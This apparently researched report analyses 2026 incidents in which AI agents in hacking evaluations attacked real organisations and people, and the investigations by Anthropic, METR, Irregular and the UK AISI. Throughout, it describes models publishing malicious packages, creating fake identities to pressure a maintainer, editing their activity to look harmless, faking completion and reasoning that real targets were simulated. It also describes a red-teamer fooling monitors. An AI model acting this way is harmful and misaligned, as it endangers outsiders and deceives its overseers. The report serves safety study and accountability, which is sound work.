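Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. The AI agents it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR's outside inquiry, and found the January incident among the missed transcripts.

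The next search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter picked out the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This makes it much less likely that Anthropic again looked in the wrong place. It is weaker evidence of how well Claude recognises an incident when it reads one, because four known cases are a small test. A reviewer that overlooked half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. A model may also be an unreliable reviewer. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitoring systems on the incidents, a model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating an attack as harmless.

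### What the models wrote and what they answered

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents more to faults in the test set-up than in the models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for parts of a simulation. The evidence for this was the models' chain of thought.

Mythos 5's reasoning mostly describes a simulation. At action 81 of 1,881, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it recognised that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It decided this partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for websites' identities), which were in fact genuine, and partly because the systems showed the year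 as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

A transcript alone cannot show whether a model believed what it wrote in such passages or was making an excuse. Anthropic therefore questioned the models. It cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a message from a human, such as a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the reply. When questioned shortly after it committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its replies. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

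Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. It did so 27% of the time, compared with 13% in ordinary replies. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

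Answers that contradict each other cannot all be honest reports of what a model believes, but it's hard to tell which ones are. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the replies. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. The question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or the model may have given way because the question implied it was wrong, as models tend to do. This test cannot separate the two explanations.

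Anthropic next tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had seen. It showed fresh instances of the model the output of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic reports as 1%. It had described 72% as simulated and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. Three is 1% of roughly 270, so the comparison presumably covers only some of the 1,881 actions.

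Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. The fresh instances had not read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, and that statement was a good reason to discount some of the evidence. They were also answering a direct question, while the original model raised the matter only by choice. But neither difference explains why a model would keep to its first conclusion through hours of contrary evidence. The internal research model did somewhat better, though it still reached the wrong conclusion. During a long stretch of testing whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh instance.

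### Changing the evidence

In resampling, investigators stop a transcript just before the action they want to explain, edit what the model has seen, and let it continue many times. If a belief causes the action, adding evidence against that belief should make the action less frequent. Unlike questioning, this method doesn't rely on the model's own explanation of why it acted.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. Its reasoning described the company it attacked as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the incident with three additions and measured how often the model acted against the company with each: a domain-registration record showing that the business was years old, a banner on the company's system forbidding access, and a note from the operator forbidding it more forcefully.

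| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Banner forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission. The banner reduced the model's activity by about 46 percentage points and almost ended the more aggressive kind. The registration record made hardly any difference, as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real.

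The published percentages are all multiples of one forty-eighth, so Anthropic probably ran 48 replays of each version. If those replays were independent, the 95% interval for the banner's effect would run from about 28 to 64 percentage points, which is wide but far enough above zero to show that the banner clearly had an effect. For the registration record, the interval would run from a 21-point fall to a 17-point rise, so the record could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Replays that start from the same text also resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

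Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic replayed its run from action 67, when it was about to commit itself to the malicious package, with an earlier output altered to contain stronger signs of a real system. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the 88% and 45% describe the same replays, the model raised the possibility and acted anyway in at least 33% of them, since only 12% didn't mention it. In one replay it wrote that the registry looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

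When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model seems to have needed near-proof that it was on the real internet before it would stop, which is too high a bar when the action is publishing malware.

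Anthropic also tested whether the model carried on partly because it had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

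In July Anthropic had noted with some optimism that the internal research model, its most recent, stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later resampled from that moment, allowing up to ten further actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions had brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within about 120 actions half the time. But a model that has talked itself into continuing once may do so again, and Anthropic doesn't know which of these is true.

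The same model often gave up when it had a way to do so. Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a command that would end a broken task without penalty. In replays that began when the model discovered that its target had shut down, it used the command within four turns every time. In replays that began later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time.

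These experiments have their own distortions. When a replay ran for several turns, another Claude model invented the outputs of the commands. The model under test also inherited a transcript in which it had often already misbehaved, which may have encouraged it to continue. Even inserting a sentence meant to be neutral into the research model's reasoning made it back off 14% of the time, up from 5.5%. Comparisons between versions are therefore more reliable than any single rate. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising because the July explanation rested on the chain of thought, and resampling did the most to overturn it.

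### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a descriptive paragraph. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. If Mythos 5 doubted that its environment was simulated but didn't write this down, these tools might detect the doubt.

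The autoencoder and the template lens gave only faint signs that Mythos 5 doubted its environment was simulated. In 234 actions the model explicitly called the environment simulated, and for 44 of these, or 19%, the autoencoder's description indicated a real one. In one case the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real page. The template lens found activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison.

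An autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one may not reveal a hidden belief. The payment page was real, so the tool may have picked up features of the page rather than any judgement the model made about it. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about the follow-up answers. In 103 of 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But a model that writes out an argument for continuing is building a justification, whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, and they add little to what the resampling had already shown.

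### Rebuilding the situation

Resampling starts from a transcript in which something has already gone wrong, so it can't show how often a model gets into that position. To measure this, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models through them from the beginning. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the main scenario, the agent had a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The graders counted a run as severely harmful if the agent did something like fake an identity, plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into an outside system.

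Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models improved on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, did so in 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5 was an exception on this test, and the newest models had not clearly improved on those that came before it.

In every harmful run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated; in the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people it met for bots or actors. This scenario cannot distinguish a model that behaves recklessly only in simulations from one that wrongly declares real systems simulated, which would be much more worrying. A test could also make a model look safer than it is, since the model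 may behave well because it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of the test.

Another scenario used ordinary programming tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in every replication, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6 in this scenario. The results show that the tendency also appears outside hacking exercises.

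Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after Anthropic had deliberately trained it in environments that encouraged reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task.

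### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

On September 9 Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

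The evidence for recklessness is good. In many replays, Mythos 5 continued after writing that its target might be real, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real without checking whether it had permission. The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly good, though the comparison with fresh instances exaggerates the bias. Whether any model knowingly misrepresented its beliefs is much less clear, and Anthropic does not claim that one did. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and says only that the results give some reason to question whether the model's reasoning was entirely genuine.

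The July account was partly right. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times and could not, and the research model readily gave up when it had a working way out. The faulty set-up gave the models the opportunity, but it does not explain why they used it as they did.

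Anthropic's first report, in July, already quoted Mythos 5's telling statement that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and noted that a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation. But Anthropic lacked the comparisons that would have shown how little the model's conclusion depended on the evidence. It also had only one run of the research model and took a lucky ending as a possible sign of progress. A first account that rests on a model's reasoning can establish what the model did and wrote, but its explanation of why should be provisional until someone has tested whether changing the circumstances changes the behaviour. This is especially true when the account comes from the laboratory, which has an interest in finding that the test was at fault and not the model.

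### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its models' training and found no single root cause. AI classifiers searched reinforcement learning records for episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. They flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen. Most of these cases were mild, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it.

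A closer match to the PyPI incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, and excused them on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which it was. The episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were broken so that the intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it has not tested this.

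One training decision probably made matters worse. Anthropic had prepared early versions of some training environments that taught models to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake.

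To measure the effect of these environments, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on more of them. It then scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with the additional training averaged 2.8. The experiment resembles the ablation tests METR had proposed in July, except that Anthropic added training data where METR had suggested removing it. Anthropic's results are fairly strong evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but they do not show where the bias came from.

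The same test also suggests that biased reasoning is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.7 averaged about 4.6, slightly worse than Mythos 5, yet Mythos 5 was nearly four times as likely to take a severely harmful action in the simulated capture-the-flag task. Some other factor must have made Mythos 5 more prone to act on its biased reasoning, or more capable of doing so. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. The Opus 4.8 variant that attacked the simulated Hugging Face supports this, but Anthropic has not confirmed it for Mythos 5.

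### What outsiders have checked and could check

The UK AI Security Institute ran experiments on Mythos 5 after a separate incident in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project during one of the institute's tests. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, and the model often attacked even after agreeing that it would be harmful. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's revised diagnosis.

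Anthropic's replays of the same incident seem to conflict with this. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, inserted into the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. The two sets of results may be compatible if the institute's summaries described an attack that the model had already begun to prepare, since the model may be less likely to stop once it has begun.

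METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four of the original incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. Counted from the announcement on September 9, that period would have ended on November 4, but METR appears not to have published its findings by late November 2026. It published two other pieces on Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of research and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

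METR could test several of Anthropic's findings. It could draw a random sample from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded and look for signs of internet access that the filter missed. Anthropic says it could not check all of its graders' labels by hand, so METR could label a sample without knowing which version of a transcript each reply came from. If METR can run the models, it could repeat the main resampling experiments with its own edits, starting earlier in the transcripts and using another company's model as the grader. The January incident needs the most work because Anthropic has given it only a preliminary assessment. Interviews with staff could establish what Anthropic knew when it chose between the two versions of Mythos 5.

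Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation of what Mythos 5 wrote. But only people with access to the model can find out what it would have done if the evidence had been different.

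## Comparing incidents across companies and evaluators

Anthropic's experiments helped explain why its own models attacked outside organisations, but they couldn't show whether other companies' models would have done the same, or whether the faulty exercises had let other models onto the internet too. Answering those questions requires a set of cases to compare. METR deliberately assembled one such set in early 2026. Another emerged that summer, when several organisations found that agents in their security tests had acted against real people and companies.

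### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and in May it published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored their agents. They also answered a questionnaire. METR reused it when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI updated its answers on the key claims (METR, 2026).

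METR tested what the models could do on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they completed versions that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

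A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's planning notes. A model would have to do much of that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it.

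METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company seriously tried to shut it down. In judging motive, METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and relied more on what agents had done when nobody was trying to provoke them, including 44 documented incidents.

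### How METR collected and graded the 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* breaks down its incidents by source. In the table below, a system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, which reported anonymously | 2 |

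For the public incidents, METR had an AI agent search through documents and kept every case described in enough detail. For the 18 incidents from its own tests, METR started with more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

METR's criterion was that the agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Harm didn't have to be possible, so the collection includes cheating that could not have hurt anyone. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives examples. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application to show that it had finished its task. Another saw the correct answer by accident and widened its confidence interval so that its estimate would not look suspiciously precise.

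METR then graded each incident for overreach and for deception, with four tiers on each scale. The tier depends on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest, it could resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing or to discover it. Opus 4.7 was the agent in seven of the 44 incidents, so METR would have done better to use a model with no incidents in the collection.

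Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR sees a pattern in which agents with hard tasks routinely overreach or deceive to finish, or to look as if they have finished. The pattern appears in models from more than one developer, so an oddity in one company's training is unlikely to explain it. METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

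METR also infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, since in none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. This holds for the 44 but is weak evidence about other incidents, because one in which the agent had erased the evidence would probably never have reached METR. In July, two months after the report came out, agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their own transcripts, though only crudely.

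### Why 44 is not a rate

We can't calculate a rate from the 44 incidents because we don't know how many runs there were in which an incident could have happened. To compare companies, we would also need to know that each was equally likely to notice and report an incident, and we don't.

Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, and no public document from Google or Meta supplied any. This may be because Claude models misbehave more than others, because Anthropic looks harder, or because it publishes more of what it finds. Ranking companies by this count would penalise those that disclose most, and a company could improve its rank just by writing shorter system cards. The two private reports are anonymous, so outsiders cannot match every incident to a company. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

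METR has something closer to a rate from its own tests, because it knows how many runs it conducted. According to Secure AI Now, 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. That figure is useful to anyone who gives agents very hard tasks and accepts apparent successes without checking them. It can't be applied to ordinary use, where most tasks are easier.

### One contractor and several companies

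The summer's cases are more useful for finding causes because some of them involved the same evaluator. All four Claude intrusions happened in exercises that Irregular built. Soon after Anthropic disclosed the first three, OpenAI reported that one of its own models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

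Irregular gave its own version in August. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database (one in live use). The engineers invented a name for the company. They usually check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known real domain. The models received both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs they attacked the real domain, which they could reach because somebody had left internet access on by mistake. They exploited vulnerabilities there, extracted credentials and got into a production database.

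Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late, after hundreds of turns. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of runs. Its logs are also hard to monitor because the models are supposed to attack something, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do.

Irregular says the incident involved "a few" of its customers, which had disclosed it themselves, but doesn't name them. Two are Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta and Google may be others. The Indian Express lists Meta and Google, along with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the developers that disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents in those months. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, mentions a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark as one that exposed weaknesses in test environments.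 This makes a link to Irregular more plausible for Meta than for Google, but doesn't establish one for either.

Together, these disclosures describe a fault at a supplier that competing laboratories share, though each one alone describes only a local accident in one company's testing. Irregular reports that different models attacked the same real domain from the same exercise, so the peculiarities of one laboratory's training cannot fully explain the attacks. Determining which models were more prone to this would require the number of runs for each, which Irregular has not given.

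Irregular's interpretation warrants more caution than its description of events. Irregular insists that the later disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single scenario. The clash of names explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and apparently those by OpenAI's model, but it played no part when Mythos 5 published a malicious package or when Anthropic's research model searched for a target that had shut down. The common factor in these cases is the open internet connection. Irregular also wrote before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, from January, and as a supplier it has an obvious interest in presenting several failures as one.

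Irregular adds that the incident shows nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken in. That is a reasonable argument about capabilities but not about behaviour, because poor protection doesn't explain why the models tried to break in. Irregular says they mistook the site for part of the exercise, and OpenAI gives the same explanation for its own model. Anthropic withdrew a similar explanation after running experiments, so OpenAI's should count as provisional.

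### How these cases differ from the Hugging Face attack

The agents in the Irregular cases and the attack on Hugging Face got out in different ways, though news reports often group the incidents together. In the Irregular exercises, the internet connection was already open. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says the agents found and exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, to reach the open internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own incident in July, the internet access was deliberate.

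| Case | Who ran the environment | How the agents reached the internet | Relevant instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | They broke out through a software server | Use only one specified vulnerability |
| Irregular exercises | Irregular, for its customers | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | You have no internet access |
| AISI incident | AISI | AISI allowed it | None against using the internet on outsiders |

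The differences matter for repair. Closing the connection would have prevented the Irregular cases, but OpenAI believed that it had already closed its own.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in which at least some of the models ran without their hacking filters. Many of the agents faced tasks they could not solve as intended, because the target was unreachable, the specified vulnerability was useless or the instructions were wrong. In the spring, METR had found the same link between hard tasks and overreach, mostly in other kinds of work. Impossible tasks are therefore a likely contributing cause, but investigators have mostly looked at cases that ended badly. To test this, they would also need to know how often agents with impossible tasks gave up.

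The timing of the disclosures is poor evidence of a sudden outbreak. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement and found intrusions dating back months. PBS reports that two of the first three organisations affected had not noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's July report that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, written after AISI's report, argues that agents' ability to pursue goals is outpacing the systems meant to supervise them. AISI's case strengthens that view, since its security staff found it through their own monitoring rather than a search prompted by someone else's announcement.

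### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It ran seven models through them 122 times. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team then found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

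AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and 28. In the most serious, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. On GitHub, it offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

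A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and the developers' filters were off so that it could measure the models' capabilities. It had no live monitoring of the runs. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still took unsanctioned action. These runs show that agents can behave this way even when their task is solvable, which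 the records of the Hugging Face attack could not show.

Unlike METR's catalogue, AISI's report has a denominator.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be real, but the table is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50, but the test assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

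Later experiments provide a better comparison. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays of the incident, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI built simulated versions of the evaluation and found similar problems in models from several providers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

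Incident rates also depend heavily on which runs are counted. AISI's figure of ten in 122 runs is about one in 12, while Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's rate is nearly 2,000 times lower, but it covers every security test run in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. AISI's covers two versions of one difficult challenge, with internet access deliberately allowed. The organizations also count incidents differently, so adding their totals together would mean very little. Anthropic counts four runs against the same company as one incident, AISI counts 19 actions as one, and Irregular treats several customers' disclosures as a single issue.

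### When the evaluator is also the cause

In its August report, AISI said that it intended METR to carry out an independent review and that the two were still working out its scope. METR does not appear to have published one. On October 23, AISI published an alignment investigation by its own researchers, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Each body carried out its own analysis, although Kumari calls this a joint review. Anthropic describes AISI's report as independent. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it was not independent of the incident, since it designed the test, opened the connection and failed to watch the runs.

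AISI ran the evaluation, so it has a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own decisions. AISI wrote in its report that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour in a "controlled evaluation". The discovery was important, but AISI made it by losing control of the evaluation, which put strangers on GitHub at risk. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because faults in AISI's test would make its model look better. Both agree that Mythos 5 was unusually aggressive and justified itself with bad reasoning. Because their interests are opposed, their agreement is stronger evidence than either report alone.

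In AISI's favour, it published within a week and admitted a good deal against its own interest. It said that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest security tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most evaluations only around the start of October. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in August AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

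The Irregular cases raise the same problem in a commercial setting. PBS notes that Anthropic conducted its July review together with Irregular, the contractor. Anthropic's models had carried out the break-ins after Irregular's test let them out. Working together was probably unavoidable at first, because Irregular knew how it had built the exercises and the victims needed warning quickly. But neither company was well placed to decide how much blame belonged to the other.

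METR is the obvious outsider to examine both sets of cases, but it has ties to AISI, which is one of its donors and which it describes as a partner. Attackers also broke into METR's systems this year. METR found that they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output, though it believes they never saw it. In addition, 18 of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue happened in tests that it ran itself, and it chose which incidents to include and graded them.

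None of this disqualifies METR or AISI from judging how a model behaved, which others can check if they get the transcripts. Outsiders will find it much harder to check what AISI's staff knew before July 25, whether anyone had objected to the open connection, and whether the decision to keep it was reasonable at the time. AISI is least able to judge itself on these questions, so a METR review would be most useful if it covered them.

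## Who sets the terms of an investigation

METR can ask AISI's staff what they knew before July 25 only if AISI lets it. Laboratories have the same power over anyone who investigates them. Wijk and colleagues could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to the investigation, and METR is examining the Claude intrusions because Anthropic agreed to that one. Both agreements limited what the investigators could learn.

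An investigation's independence depends partly on who chose the questions and the dates, who selected the data, and who paid the investigators. It also depends on whether the investigators could run the models and talk to staff, who controlled the final text, and whether the investigators could tell readers what the company had removed.

### What OpenAI agreed to in August

OpenAI limited the August inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the first date because a model had first gained administrator access to the shared software server that day. The second was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are reasonable for a study of that attack, but Wijk and colleagues could not check the first date because the agreement put that outside their scope. The period left out most of the earlier message boards, which went back to May, and the agents'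 later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also could not look into whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They requested data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. The data included more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. The investigators could not run HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated it.

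METR took no payment, but OpenAI controlled the model that read the transcripts. At first the model's hacking filters interfered with the work because the transcripts were full of hacking, and OpenAI had to provide a version without the filters. OpenAI also capped how much text the model could process, at 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. A less helpful company could have made the inquiry much slower without formally refusing anything.

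OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so that version paraphrases some passages. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. It commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

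In a statement at the front of the report, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can't check this, but the investigators saw the report before and after the removals. METR and Redwood had weaker terms for a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. They could not disclose redactions on their own, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

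### The charge that the inquiry was not independent

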